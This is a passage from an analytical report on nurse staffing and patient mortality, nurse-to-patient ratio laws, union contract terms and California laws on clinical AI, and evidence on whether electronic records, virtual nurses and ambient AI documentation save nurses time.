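These studies also mostly measure what happens when a ward has fewer nurses than usual or than planned. A ward that permanently employs fewer nurses might adapt by reorganizing its work, or it might do worse because its nurses are tired every day.

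### Replacing nurses with other staff

A hospital can also keep its total nursing hours the same and change who works them. Karen Lasater and colleagues studied this at 2,676 American hospitals and linked a 10% reduction in registered nurses to 7% higher odds of death, according to Fox's *Team nursing could lead to patient deaths, higher costs, says study*. HealthDay's *Cutting Proportion of RNs on Care Teams Tied to Worse Outcomes* (2024) reports that outcomes were worse even when total nursing hours stayed the same.

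The researchers projected 10,947 more deaths a year if every hospital made such a cut, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024). Hospitals would also lose money because patients would stay longer. Wolters Kluwer (2024), the journal's publisher, puts the loss at $5 million a year for a typical 500-bed hospital. These projections assume that the lower share of nurses causes the deaths, which a comparison between hospitals can't establish.

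The American Organization for Nursing Leadership (AONL), which represents nurse executives, objected that the study used data from before the pandemic and misdescribed what hospitals now do. AONL's *Misleading Research Fuels Unnecessary Fears About Innovative Health Care Advancements* (2024) says that today's care models include advanced technology and are not a return to the old practice of substituting cheaper staff. AONL is right that a ward with assistants and a virtual nurse differs from a ward with only more assistants. That difference is a reason to test the new model, but it is not evidence that the model is safe.

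Studies of individual wards are less clear about assistants than about registered nurses. Zaranko and colleagues found no link between support workers' hours and deaths. They found none for temporary agency nurses either, which suggests that knowing the ward and its staff matters as well as having a licence. But Saville and colleagues found that a day short of support staff was almost as dangerous as a day short of registered nurses (7% against 8%). Griffiths and colleagues found higher mortality when wards had either unusually few or unusually many assistants. Managers may send extra assistants when patients are sicker, which would explain the higher mortality when there were unusually many.

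So assistants probably do help keep patients alive, but there is little evidence that they can stand in for registered nurses.

### Laws that limit patients per nurse

The ideal test would randomly assign hospitals to have more or fewer nurses. Nobody has done that, but a law that forces only some hospitals to hire nurses can come close, because researchers can compare how the two groups of hospitals change. Economists call this a natural experiment.

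The Australian state of Queensland introduced minimum staffing ratios at selected hospitals in 2016. *Effects of nurse-to-patient ratio legislation on nurse staffing and patient mortality* (McHugh, Aiken and colleagues, 2021) compared 27 of those hospitals with 28 that had similar patients but no ratios. Two years later, the odds of death had fallen by 11% at the hospitals with ratios and risen by 7% at the others, though that rise could be due to chance. Where nurses had one fewer patient each, the odds of death fell by 7%, almost exactly as expected from the Pennsylvania study. The researchers calculated that fewer readmissions and shorter stays saved more than twice what the additional nurses cost.

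This is the strongest evidence for the unions' first claim, but it has weaknesses. The state chose which hospitals got ratios, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. Only 36 of the 55 hospitals had reliable staffing figures. Queensland's health department also helped pay for the evaluation of its own policy, although it commissioned the University of Pennsylvania to do the work (Queensland Health's *Nurse-to-patient ratios*).

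California's law took effect in 2004 and later limited nurses on ordinary wards to five patients each. Cook and colleagues divided 294 hospitals into four groups by their staffing before the law. They tracked failure to rescue, the share of patients with a serious complication who died.

| Patients per nurse, 2000–2002 | Patients per nurse, 2005–2006 | Failure to rescue, 2000–2002 | Failure to rescue, 2005–2006 |
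|---|---|---|---|
| 7.06 | 4.71 | 17.7% | 15.5% |
| 5.43 | 4.27 | 17.1% | 13.9% |
| 4.57 | 3.90 | 16.8% | 12.9% |
| 3.44 | 3.45 | 16.0% | 12.7% |

The hospitals in the first row improved the least, but they should have improved the most if the additional nurses were saving lives. Failure to rescue fell by 2.2 percentage points there and by 3.3 points at the hospitals in the last row, where staffing hadn't changed. A more careful statistical analysis also found no effect of staffing.

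The Californian data weaken the unions' case in that they count against a large benefit from having fewer patients per nurse, but they don't count against a small one. If the Pennsylvania figure applied, going from 7.06 to 4.71 patients per nurse would by itself have cut failure to rescue from 17.7% to about 15.5%. That is the whole observed fall, so none of it would be explained by whatever improved care at the other hospitals. But when Cook and colleagues compared Californian hospitals before the law, each additional patient per nurse was associated with only 0.3 percentage points more failure to rescue. An effect of that size would have produced an improvement of 0.7 points, which their study could easily have missed.

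The hospitals may also have paid for the additional nurses by cutting other spending. Before the law took effect, unions warned that hospitals might cut other staff and give their work to nurses. Cook and colleagues had no data on whether this happened. They suggest that additional nurses may help only alongside other improvements.

Other researchers have been more positive about California. The American Federation of Teachers, a union that also represents nurses, reviews their work in *Policies to Achieve Hospital Nurse Staffing Adequacy*. It says large studies found fewer deaths and less failure to rescue after staffing improved, and that people call the results "mixed" because of smaller studies of complications on individual units.

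Complications are a poor measure of safety because somebody has to notice and record them, while deaths are much harder to overlook. In California, recorded bedsores became more common at the hospitals with the most nurses, even as their patients' survival improved. Cook and colleagues suspected that nurses there had become better at spotting sores that patients already had on arrival, and dropped the measure. Dietermann, Winter and colleagues (2021), in *The impact of nurse staffing levels on nursing-sensitive patient outcomes*, note general agreement that better-staffed wards detect more bedsores. A ward that cuts nurses could therefore record fewer complications and appear to get safer.

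Massachusetts passed a narrower law in 2014, limiting intensive-care nurses to one or two patients each, depending on how ill the patients were. Anica Law and colleagues reported in 2018 that deaths and complications had not fallen further there than in other states. But intensive-care nurses in Massachusetts already had fewer than two patients each on average, and the law changed staffing very little, so the result is weak evidence about whether better staffing protects patients.

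The studies disagree partly because they measure different things. Aiken and colleagues examined whether patients do better at hospitals that employ more nurses, so their results include the effect of everything else those hospitals do well. Needleman and colleagues examined what happens when a ward is missing a nurse it needs that day. The studies of ratio laws measure what happens when a hospital has to hire nurses, including the effects of whatever it cuts to pay them. All three findings could be correct. Patients are probably safer with more registered nurses, particularly when the alternative is an unexpected shortage on the ward. It is much less certain whether one more patient per nurse raises the odds of death by 7%, or by 1% or 2%.

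### When software does some of the work

Almost none of this research comes from wards with AI. Aiken's patients had their operations in the 1990s, and the data used by Saville and by Morioka end in March 2020. The English hospital that Griffiths and colleagues studied recorded vital signs in an electronic system, and low staffing was still dangerous there. But they didn't compare it with a hospital that lacked the system, and recording vital signs is very different from predicting which patients will deteriorate.

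The older studies therefore can't be used to predict that going from five patients per nurse to seven on a ward with AI would raise the odds of death by 14%. When a ward in those studies was short of a nurse, fewer people had to do the same work. Losing a nurse may do less harm if software takes over some of that work, or more harm if the software produces false alarms that the remaining nurses have to answer.

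One of Needleman's findings supports the optimists. Shifts with unusually many admissions, transfers and discharges were associated with a 4% higher hazard of death, independently of any shortage of nurses. Griffiths and colleagues found a similar association for days with many admissions per nurse. This suggests that the danger comes from too much work for the nurses available, not from the number of nurses as such. If so, software that reduced the work of admitting a patient could save lives in the same way as adding a nurse.

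But software can replace only so many nurses by doing paperwork. The nurses in Singapore spent 117 minutes of a shift entering data. Suppose a nurse with five patients and a twelve-hour shift does the same, and ignore the time when she is doing two things at once. She has about 121 minutes per patient for everything else. If AI did all the data entry perfectly and she never had to check it, she could take a sixth patient and still give each of them 120 minutes. If it did only half, she couldn't take a sixth without giving each patient noticeably less time. With seven patients, she would have 103 minutes for each, 18 fewer than before, even with perfect software. The software doesn't do the work she used to do in those 18 minutes, so the older studies still apply to that lost time.

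## The case that control of the technology decides its effect

The American Nurses Association and many nursing researchers hold that the same tool can help or harm patients, depending on who controls it. Software that drafts notes gives a nurse more time with each patient if her hospital keeps her workload the same, and less if the hospital assigns her two more patients. In *Kaiser Permanente nurses hit picket line to protest recent layoffs and AI* (Gomez, 2025), Eric Newsom, an intensive-care nurse on the picket line, said that if AI comes, "we want it to improve the time we have with you".

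George Demiris, Antonia Villarruel and Connie Ulrich, nursing researchers at the University of Pennsylvania, made this case in an interview with Penn LDI, the university's health economics institute. They expect AI mainly to move nurses' time from paperwork back to patients, as long as hospitals introduce it thoughtfully. They think the worst mistake would be to treat it primarily as a way to cut costs, which could burden nurses and drive some out of health care.

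Many nurses seem to agree that AI's effect depends on the circumstances. Wells and colleagues, writing in the association's journal, cite a survey of more than 1,000 nurses. In it, 76% thought AI might or would be helpful in health care, and 19% wanted it kept out of patient care entirely.

The view is almost impossible to disprove when stated this generally, since nearly any tool can do good or harm depending on how people use it. It is useful only if its supporters can name the conditions that matter and hospitals can be made to meet them.

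### The conditions

Supporters of this view usually start with who chooses the tool. In *Brad Goettl wants bedside nurses to help decide how hospitals use AI* (Hagland, 2026), Goettl, chief nursing officer of the American Nurses Enterprise, which includes the American Nurses Association, says that a hospital redesigning emergency triage needs to involve both a triage nurse and a nurse who specializes in computer systems. Some AI companies employ doctors but no nurses, and may miss problems as a result. On a children's ward, for example, software that drafts notes from recorded conversations has to distinguish the patient from family members.

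Another condition is evidence, and the Pennsylvania researchers want nurses to ask whether anyone has tested a system on patients like theirs. A model trained on data with few old or rural patients may miss warning signs in those groups. A model's accuracy can also change as patients and working practices change, which the researchers call "algorithmic drift". Even after a good first test, someone has to pay to keep measuring accuracy.

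Nurses also need to be able to overrule the tool. The Markup's *Kaiser Permanente nurses say technology is making their jobs* (2026) reports that in National Nurses United's 2024 survey of more than 2,000 nurses, two-thirds said their assessment had at some point disagreed with a computer's prediction. The nurses may often have been wrong, and a right to overrule is worth having only if they are sometimes right when the software is wrong.

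The remaining condition concerns where the saved time goes, and it matters most to the argument between optimists and critics. Wells and colleagues say that less administrative work can't be the only measure of success. But the association's own AI think tank agreed on five priorities, and none of them deals with saved time directly:

- guardrails for AI, led by nurses
- a practical guide to using it
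- better training in AI
- lobbying on policy
- collaboration with other groups

A hospital could support all five and still give each nurse more patients. The association has backed a federal limit on patients per nurse since 2023, but as a separate campaign.

### Objections from both sides

People who want faster adoption say that such conditions delay useful tools. In 2026, hospital groups, health plans and technology companies objected to a California bill on AI in patient care. They said its definition of AI was too broad and could cover tools that were already regulated and widely used, according to KALW's *This bill could put limits on AI in healthcare* (2026). Governor Gavin Newsom made a similar complaint in 2025 when he vetoed a bill on automated decisions at work. He objected that it required notices even for harmless tools and restricted employers too broadly, according to HR Dive.

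Delaying a useful model can harm patients. Goettl describes a patient whose heart rate rises from 87 to 92, 107 and then 125 over six hours. A simple alarm goes off only at 125. A model might warn staff sooner by connecting the earlier rise with a borderline fever, one episode of vomiting in the nurse's notes and a previous infection in the patient's record. If the model works, patients go without those warnings during the months a committee spends reviewing it. The hospital has to test the model to know whether it works, but it can reduce the delay by running the model on current patients without showing staff the alerts, then comparing the alerts with what happens to those patients.

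Critics of AI worry that hospitals will agree to conditions and then ignore them. The California Nurses Association, an affiliate of National Nurses United, has a contract that requires Kaiser to notify it of new technology, but the union told The Markup that Kaiser sometimes fails to do so. The union now asks its members to report new tools they come across and is trying to keep its own count. Kaiser declined to give The Markup a list of its AI systems.

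In the same dispute, though, the union stopped a pilot in which cameras would have replaced the nurses who sit with confused patients. This changed how Kaiser used the technology, but nobody knows whether it made those patients safer.

### What nurses have won in contracts

Union contracts are the most direct way for nurses to set conditions. Several now mention AI:

- **HCA.** Nurses at 17 of the chain's hospitals, in six states, ratified three-year contracts that give them a say in how new technology is introduced, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Nurses secure AI protections from HCA*.
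- **Sutter Davis.** This Californian hospital's first contract with its nurses has almost the same wording, which National Nurses United's *Davis nurses approve first contract* describes as protection against untested technology.
- **New York.** Contracts that ended the strikes of early 2026 let a nurse's clinical judgement take precedence over advice from AI, and let nurses raise concerns about it without fear of reprisals, according to The Lamp, an Australian nurses' magazine. Fortune (2026) reports that about 10,500 nurses at Mount Sinai and Montefiore ratified deals with AI protections on 11 February, while NewYork-Presbyterian's nurses were still on strike.
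- **Allegheny General.** About 1,500 nurses and nurse practitioners at this Pittsburgh hospital ratified a contract in October 2026 that runs until 13 October 2029. It includes an agreement on AI to protect staffing ratios and nurses' clinical judgement, according to Goldstein (2026), in *AGH nurses celebrate after approving three-year contract with staffing, salary increases*.

The New York nurses won their agreement eight months before nurses at Allegheny General won theirs. The Allegheny General agreement was the hospital's first, though a headline in *Pittsburgh nurses win AI guiderails as use of the technology soars* (Pittsburgh Post-Gazette, 2026) called it simply "a first".

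A clause that gives nurses a say in how technology is introduced still allows managers to consult a committee of nurses, hear that a tool is bad and buy it anyway. The New York clause is stronger for a nurse who disagrees with a recommendation, but it doesn't limit how many patients she has while she decides whether to disagree.

Allegheny General's agreement looks more useful because it links AI to staffing ratios. If it works as the union describes, managers can't use new software as a reason to give each nurse more patients. A breach would also be fairly easy to prove by counting each nurse's patients, whereas it is hard to show that software has undermined a nurse's judgement.

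The agreement still depends on the hospital keeping to its staffing ratios. At a rally in August, before the new contract, Jeff Perry, a nurse who works across ten of the hospital's units, told managers, "You need to abide by our staffing ratio" (Goldstein, 2026, *AGH nurses emphasize need for safe staffing levels*). The hospital's nurses then voted 99% in favour of authorizing a strike. The threat of a strike probably did more to secure the new terms than any argument about AI, and nurses may need to threaten one again if the hospital breaks those terms.

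Contracts bind only the employers that sign them, and most American nurses don't belong to a union. Contracts also expire, and a three-year contract has to cover tools that nobody has yet seen. AI was a major issue in the 2026 negotiations at Munson Hospital in Michigan, where the local union's president, Laura Nilsson, told members that "there's a lot of unknowns", according to Interlochen Public Radio (2026).

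### Fifteen minutes a call

Controlling the technology also includes controlling what it records about nurses. The longest-running dispute over this is at Kaiser Permanente, which provides health care to about 12 million people, mostly in California. About 1,000 of its nurses advise patients by phone from call centres.

Seven current and former advice nurses told The Markup that managers routinely criticize those who spend more than 15 minutes on a call, or summon them to performance meetings. They said call length affects their monthly scores, and that other software tries to predict each day whether they are being unproductive. Nurses have to follow a script and give no more than two or three pieces of advice. They once had about ten minutes after a call to finish their notes or recover from a distressing conversation, but at busy times they now get 30 seconds or less.

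One nurse spoke to an elderly woman who cared for her daughter and had just learned that she herself was dying of cancer. The nurse wanted to take time to comfort her but held back, afraid that it would hurt her own score. Another nurse, Raquel Alvarez Sanchez, stayed on the phone with a suicidal man for more than an hour until the police reached him, though she knew the call would distort her average for weeks.

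The effect of one long call depends on how close the nurse's average already is to the 15-minute limit. Suppose she takes 25 calls a day and one lasts 60 minutes. If her other calls average 14 minutes, she needs 45 of them, or about two days' work, to bring her average back down to 15. If they average 14.8 minutes, she needs 225, or about two weeks' work. A limit on the average can therefore penalize a single act of good care, mostly for nurses who already give patients as much time as they can.

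Kaiser denies the central allegation. A spokesperson said the company "does not use Average Handle Time to assess agent performance" or enforce limits on call time. Kaiser says its call-centre tools support quality assurance and that humans review them. The seven nurses, some of them union representatives, aren't a random sample of 1,000, but several describe attending meetings where managers' only criticism of a call was its length. The monthly score sheets would probably settle the matter. Managers could also be pressing nurses about call length informally without scoring it, so both sides might believe they were telling the truth.

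The evidence that patients suffer is weaker. Advice nurses rarely find out what happens after a call, and a 2024 request for state records turned up no patient complaints about Kaiser's call times. But patients might not complain if they never learned what advice they had missed.

Much of this monitoring needs no AI, since a stopwatch can measure the length of a call. AI adds the ability to judge how a nurse talks. From summer to November 2024, Kaiser tested a program that scored the empathy and tone of nurses and patients. Nurses petitioned against it, and one said it "would grade us wrong all the time". Nicolle Pillion, who has a hoarse voice and answers patients' calls at Kaiser, said she had struggled with technology that scores her empathy (Johnson, 2026, *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded*). Kaiser ended the test, but managers told union representatives that they might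 bring the program back.

Monitoring extends beyond Kaiser. *AI is making hospital nursing professionals feel watched* (Diaz, 2026) reports a September survey in which 65% of hospital nursing professionals described behavioural tracking. That term could cover anything from a badge that records a nurse's location to a program that rates her tone of voice, so the figure doesn't mean that two-thirds of nurses work under the conditions described at Kaiser.

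### Laws on what AI may be called

Some states have begun by regulating the professional titles and terms used for AI. Oregon's House Bill 2748, passed in 2025, bars anything that isn't human, including an AI agent, from using nursing titles such as registered nurse. California followed that October with AB 489, which the Governor of California (2025) listed among newly signed laws as a measure on "deceptive terms or letters" in health professions. It bars companies that develop or deploy AI from implying that the system holds a health care licence.

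These laws should stop patients from believing that a program is a nurse, but they don't restrict what the program does. A company can rename its "AI nurse" a "care assistant" and sell it for the same tasks at the same price. Munjal Shah of Hippocratic AI already refuses to call his agents nurses, so his company has to change little to comply, although the laws might also cover a product name such as Nurse Co-Pilot.

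California also requires hospitals, clinics and doctors' offices to tell patients when generative AI produced a message about clinical matters, and to explain how to reach a human. LegiList's *AB 2575* (2026) summarizes part of this existing law. No disclosure is necessary if a licensed professional reads and reviews the message first. This exemption is reasonable when a nurse reviews the message carefully, but it also removes the disclosure when a nurse approves forty messages in a few minutes.

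### California's new limits on what AI may do

On 30 September 2026, Newsom signed one bill that nurses wanted and vetoed another. AB 1979, which he signed, forbids hospitals, clinics and doctors' offices to let AI independently perform any clinical function legally reserved for licensed professionals. AI also can't direct unlicensed staff to perform such a function. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, and licensing boards will enforce it, according to Paubox's *California bill would bar AI from replacing licensed clinical judgment* (2026).

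AB 1979's provision on unlicensed staff may prove the most important for nurses. To save money, a hospital could have an unlicensed assistant record a patient's symptoms and carry out whatever the software recommended, with no registered nurse involved. The bill rules that out when the task legally requires a nurse, but the hospital can still use the assistant for everything else.

The April version of the bill, described in the California Assembly's *AB 1979* (2026), would require a licensed professional to exercise independent judgement before approving a clinical decision based on software. It would leave AI free to handle documentation that involves no professional judgement. That distinction is difficult to draw because documentation can affect treatment even when it includes no treatment decision. For example, if a chart summary omits a drug, the next nurse may make a treatment decision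 based on that omission.

AB 1979 also doesn't specify how much time a nurse must have to make her judgement, and a rushed approval looks the same in the record as a careful one.

Two other new laws relate to the conditions nurses have asked for. One requires companies that build clinical decision tools to make a reasonable effort to limit any bias they know of or could foresee, according to the Governor of California's *California’s nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026). The other, SB 947, stops employers from relying solely on AI to discipline or fire someone. The California Senate's *The California tech bills passed in session’s final hours* (2026) explains that if an automated system was the main evaluator, a human has to review and corroborate the decision, and the employee can ask to see the data behind it. SB 947 might let Kaiser's advice nurses see their data, but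 it wouldn't end the meetings they describe, because human managers already run them.

### Who is responsible for a wrong recommendation

AB 2575, the bill that Newsom vetoed, would have required hospitals to tell staff that they could override a clinical decision tool when their judgement or the standard of care required it, according to the California Assembly's *AB 2575* (2026). The bill would also have banned retaliation against workers for overriding the tool or for complying with it. Azra Bihorac, a physician, points out in Nonalgorithmic's *California kept clinical judgment in the law* (2026) that California has therefore left judgement with clinicians without protecting those who use it to disagree with the software.

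After a nurse makes a mistake, a state licensing board can restrict or withdraw her licence, and a court can separately award damages to the patient. Only the nurse holds a licence, so telling the board that the software recommended the action isn't a complete defence.

Suppose a model rates a patient's risk of sepsis as low, the nurse accepts the rating without repeating the measurements, and the patient becomes critically ill. The board would consider whether a competent nurse would have relied on the rating in those circumstances. In a lawsuit, the patient would have to show that someone's care fell below an acceptable standard and caused the harm. Hospitals are generally liable for the negligence of nurses they employ. They can also be liable for their own decisions, such as buying a poorly tested model or giving nurses no time to check its ratings. The patient might also sue the developer.

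The developer could then argue that the nurse should have overridden the rating and that her failure to do so was a "superseding cause", a later event so important that it ends an earlier party's responsibility for the harm. According to a California Assembly analysis, AB 2575 would have barred companies that developed, modified or used an AI tool from making this argument. National Nurses United supported the ban because it didn't want companies to scapegoat health workers. The defence probably helps developers more than hospitals, since a hospital would usually have to pay for its own nurse's negligence anyway.

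If the nurse instead overrules the wrong rating and calls a doctor, the patient gets treatment and has no grounds to sue, so the nurse's main risk is retaliation by her employer. Pa Vue, a Kaiser call-centre nurse and union representative, told The Markup that she had seen nurses receive lower scores for going against software recommendations. AB 2575 would have given workers a legal remedy for retaliation, according to CalMatters. California law already protects health workers who complain about unsafe care, but a nurse who quietly overrides a rating may not have made a complaint.

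A nurse at the bedside doesn't know whether the software's rating is right. If she overrules it and it was right, the record will show that she ignored a warning. If she follows it and it was wrong, she can say she relied on the hospital's own software. This gives her a reason to follow the rating even when she doubts it, and a rule that merely permits her to disagree does little to change that. The Pennsylvania researchers call responsibility for AI errors an unresolved question and want nurses involved in settling it before something goes wrong.

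### Limits on patients per nurse

Unlike these laws, minimum staffing rules at least partly determine what happens to the time that software saves. A hospital in California can't give a nurse on an ordinary ward more than five patients, however good its software is.

Hospitals that break California's limit can avoid a penalty if the shortage was unpredictable and they had tried everyone on their on-call list. Previously, the list had to contain at least 10% of the hospital's registered nurses. According to the California Hospital Association's *Bill Tracker*, a 2025 law that the association opposed redefined the list as nurses who were on call for that shift and unit or assigned to regular relief shifts.

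Where staffing limits come from contracts or committees, the two sides may disagree about what they have signed. NYSNA's *Fearless Albany Med Nurses Achieve Contract* celebrates "enforceable safe staffing ratios" at Albany Medical Center in New York. Announcing what appears to be the same contract, the hospital said that its clinical staffing committee, which includes nurses and managers, would continue to set its staffing plans. Both statements could be accurate if the contract enforces the committee's plans, but the protection would then depend on who holds a majority on the committee.

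The Joint Commission, a private body that accredits most American hospitals, made staffing one of its national performance goals in 2026, a change Wells and colleagues credit to years of work by the American Nurses Association. Goal 12 requires accredited hospitals to have enough competent staff for their patients' needs, but it doesn't set a nurse-to-patient ratio. A hospital could argue that its software has reduced the need for nurses, and an inspector would have to decide whether that was true, whereas with a fixed ratio the inspector would only have to count nurses and patients.

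Even a fixed nurse-to-patient ratio doesn't guarantee that patients get the time software saves. Suppose a nurse has five patients, the legal maximum, and software saves her an hour of charting per shift. The hospital can't give her a sixth patient, but it can dismiss the nursing assistant who helped her wash and move the five she has. If that adds an hour to her work, she has no more time than before, even though the hospital has obeyed the law.

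## Do electronic records, virtual nurses and AI note-taking save nurses time?

People who argue over who gets the time that software saves assume that it saves some. Researchers have tested this assumption longest with electronic health records, timing nurses with and without them since the 1980s.

### When charts went electronic

*Impact of Information and Communication Technologies on Nursing Care* (Rouleau, Gagnon and colleagues, 2017) summarized 22 reviews of how computers affect nursing. Seven of the reviews covered documentation time. Six reported that it fell, six that it rose and three that it didn't change. These counts overlap because several reviews included studies with conflicting results.

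One of the seven was a review that combined timings published between 1990 and early 2004. When researchers measured whole shifts, nurses with bedside computers spent 24.5% less time documenting than nurses with paper charts. When they measured the time per patient, documentation took 8% to 128% longer with computers in all three studies. The 128% increase was among home-care nurses who filled in a form on a handheld device. Both findings can be right if some entries take longer but others, such as readings that a monitor sends straight to the chart, take almost no time.

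Later results are worse. *A systematic review of the impact of health information technology* (2020), which covers studies published from 2004 to 2019, found that documentation time rose with electronic records. The average increase was 22% in studies that measured time in one unit and 46% in those that used another. Some systems still left nurses with more time for direct care or for talking to colleagues, so longer charting didn't always take time away from patients. These later figures probably better reflect the records that hospitals use now.

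Computers sometimes change how nurses handle records without saving them time. Before two intensive care units at the veterans' hospital in Minneapolis got computers, their nurses spent 17% of their time charting and 7% gathering data. Afterwards they spent 10% charting, 4% gathering data and 10% entering or reviewing data at computer terminals, so the total stayed at 24%.

### Why a computer can slow charting down

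An electronic record saves time mostly when a nurse needs to find something. The nurse doesn't have to look for a paper folder that a doctor has taken, or copy a blood pressure reading from one form to another. Rouleau and colleagues also cite evidence that nurses spend less time on spoken handovers once the information is in the record.

However, electronic charts tend to require more entries. Nurses often have to document the same thing in several places, according to an article from AACN, the American critical-care nurses' association. The article also describes an employer that had kept many burdensome entries because it thought regulators required them, then found they didn't.

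A hospital can add a field to an electronic chart almost for free, but nurses have to fill it in every shift. If a field takes five seconds and a nurse completes it three times a shift for each of five patients, it adds 75 seconds to the shift. Twenty such fields add 25 minutes, which could easily cancel out the time saved by not looking for folders.

Poorly designed electronic records add to nurses' work. Some nurses in the studies that Rouleau and colleagues cover couldn't find information they considered essential. Others said the record had no place for much of what they did, such as sitting with a dying patient and holding their hand. They can leave that work unrecorded, or tick the boxes and write a separate note as well.

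Measured time savings also depend on how soon after a system's launch a study is done. In the early research, clinicians observed within three months of launch had cut their documentation time per shift by 34% on average, compared with 10% in studies done longer after launch. This might be because hospitals often provide extra support around a launch and then withdraw it. Clinicians may also use more of the system's functions as they get to know it. A trial in the first few weeks may therefore overstate how much time new software saves.

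The countries with the worst nursing shortages have the least evidence. Osman, Asah-Ofori and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Electronic Health Records on Nurses and Nursing Care*, found 41 studies from low- and middle-income countries, only nine of them from sub-Saharan Africa. In these studies, electronic records generally improved documentation, but nurses also reported heavier workloads, disrupted routines and less contact with patients. Most of the studies used unvalidated measures, including questionnaires.

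### Pressure ulcers and falls

An electronic record that takes longer to fill in could still be worth having if it makes patients safer. *The impact of an electronic health record on nurse sensitive patient outcomes* (Dowding, Turley and Garrido, 2011) covered 29 Kaiser hospitals in California between 2003 and 2009, when they were introducing electronic records with built-in risk assessments. The study tracked pressure ulcers (bedsores) and falls, two kinds of harm that nurses can help prevent. It used an interrupted time series to test whether, when the records were introduced, either rate changed by more than its existing trend would predict.

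After electronic records were introduced, nurses completed more assessments of pressure ulcer risk, and the rate of ulcers that patients developed in hospital fell by 13%. There was no clear change in fall risk assessments or falls. This pattern makes sense if the records work by prompting nurses. A prompt to assess a patient's skin can lead to a different mattress or more frequent turning, but identifying a high fall risk doesn't ensure that someone is there to help when the patient stands up.

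The ulcer result is weaker than it looks. Ulcer rates were falling over the period regardless of the records, and they differed between northern and southern California, so other factors were clearly affecting them. Better documentation may also have changed which ulcers hospitals counted. Cook and colleagues dropped bedsores as a measure because of this kind of problem.

### Virtual nurses

Virtual nurses, who work by video, can take over some of the paperwork without any AI. *Virtual Nursing for the Care of Hospitalized Patients* (Muir, Maye and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest survey of the nurses that virtual nurses are supposed to help. Between December 2023 and March 2024, 880 bedside nurses at 418 American hospitals answered questions about their hospitals' virtual nurses.

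Most of the nurses (57%) said virtual nurses hadn't reduced their workload, including 10% who said it had gone up. The other 43%, or 366 nurses, reported a reduction, but only 70 said it was large. Those 70 were 8% of all respondents and 19% of those who noticed a reduction, though the paper's abstract could be read as saying they were 8% of those who noticed one. Nurses were a little more positive about quality, with just over half thinking virtual nurses improved care and 4% thinking they made it worse.

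The nurses' comments suggest that the results depend on what the virtual nurse does. Several praised virtual nurses who handled admissions and discharges, which involve long questionnaires and lists of medicines. But the most common job, which 53% of respondents mentioned, was observing patients. A virtual nurse who sees a confused patient climbing out of bed has to phone someone on the ward, and one bedside nurse complained of a colleague "calling me 50 times". Observation may prevent falls, but there is little reason to expect it to reduce the bedside nurse's workload. Because the survey combines observation with admissions work, it may understate how much time virtual nurses save on paperwork.

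Bedside nurses also had to repeat work. Some rechecked medication lists that a virtual nurse had compiled, and others retaught patients who hadn't trusted or listened to the person on the screen. Khairat and Clipper (2025), in *Virtual Nursing and the Future of Workforce Sustainability*, point out that the survey didn't establish whether virtual nurses could write directly in patients' records. If they couldn't, someone on the ward had to enter the information again.

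Khairat and Clipper also note that the survey measures what nurses perceive. Nobody timed their work or compared their wards with similar ones that had no virtual nurses. A nurse whose ward lost a staff member when the virtual nurse arrived might report no relief even if the virtual nurse did an hour of her paperwork.

*Virtual Nursing Pilot in the Inpatient Setting* (Gorbenko, Bailon and colleagues, 2026) gives a more favourable account of a 35-bed ward at Mount Sinai Hospital in New York. Bedside nurses were wary at first but came to like the virtual nurses and felt they did less paperwork and overtime. They still had to open a separate program to request help. Virtual nurses couldn't print discharge papers on the ward, so bedside nurses had to find and print them. One nurse said an admission that should have taken half an hour took more than an hour when the patient needed an interpreter.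 The researchers interviewed only 16 people, including managers of the project, and didn't measure time either.

Virtual nurses use nursing time even when they help the ward. If a virtual nurse spends 30 minutes on an admission that would have taken the bedside nurse just as long, the ward gains half an hour of nursing time but the health system gains none. Virtual nursing eases a shortage only if the nurses doing it wouldn't otherwise have worked at a bedside. That may be true of some, since the virtual nurses at Mount Sinai had chosen remote work for personal reasons.

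### How AI fills in a chart

Ambient documentation could save nurses time without taking up another nurse's time. It is harder to build for nurses than for doctors because most of what nurses chart isn't prose. *Empowering Healthcare Practitioners with Language Models* (2025) explains that nurses work mainly in flowsheets, which are large tables with several tabs and hundreds of rows. Each row is for one kind of observation, such as pain score or the state of a dressing.

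Suppose a nurse says that a patient's dressing is dry, that he can't put any weight on his left leg and that he has drunk 200 millilitres of water. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation Based Nurse Observation Extraction* (2026) describes a way to turn dictation like this into chart entries. With recording and review added, the process looks like this:

1. A microphone picks up her words and speech recognition software turns them into text.
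2. A language model splits the text into segments that contain clinical facts, here the dressing, the leg and the drink.
3. For each segment, the software searches the list of possible chart fields for likely matches. It also looks up similar segments from the past, together with their correct entries. The developers attach a description to each field, because a bare label such as "weight-bearing status" may not be enough for the model to use it correctly.
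4. The model uses these fields and examples to draft an entry for each segment.
5. The nurse reviews the drafts, corrects them and files them in the chart.

Software can phrase a finding in a doctor's note in many acceptable ways, but a flowsheet entry has to go in the right row with a permitted value. If the software enters the 200 millilitres the patient drank as fluid lost, his fluid balance will be wrong by 400 millilitres. Other programs may then use the wrong number, and they can't use context to detect the mistake, as a person reading a note might.

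The software can also only record what is said aloud. A doctor's appointment is mostly conversation, which covers much of what the doctor needs to write down. OR Manager's *Ambient AI reshapes nursing workflows and boosts patient interaction* (2025) points out that nurses do a lot of their work with their hands and often in silence. If a nurse looks at a wound without describing it aloud, the software can't record what the nurse saw.

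Hospitals have responded by training nurses to say more aloud as they work. Mercy (2025) is one of nine American health systems helping Microsoft develop its Dragon Copilot software for nurses, and its nurses tested the product by narrating their care. According to AONL's *Understanding nurse communication key to effective ambient AI use*, many were uncomfortable doing this, so Mercy trained them to state each task specifically. Narration can help patients understand their care, but it takes time, and others in a shared room can hear it.

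### Thirty-six minutes a shift

The most impressive figure for nurses comes from Bon Secours Mercy Health, a separate health system based in Cincinnati. In a case study in *Nurse Leader*, summarized in HealthExec's *Ambient AI can win big for nursing*, Brian Weirich and two colleagues there reported that nurses with an average of 4.5 patients saved 20.6 minutes per 12-hour shift by using ambient documentation. They calculated that it could save 36.3 minutes.

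The 36.3 minutes is an extrapolation of what the health system might save if every unit did as well as the best ones. Weirich and his colleagues attribute the gap between the average and best units to leadership rather than the product, but a case study can't establish that. The best units might have had more talkative patients or quieter rooms.

They might also have been lucky. Suppose five units each save 20 minutes, but chance moves each measurement by up to eight minutes in either direction. The unit with the best result will typically appear to save about 25 minutes, although it is no better than the others, and a hospital that copied everything it did would still save 20.

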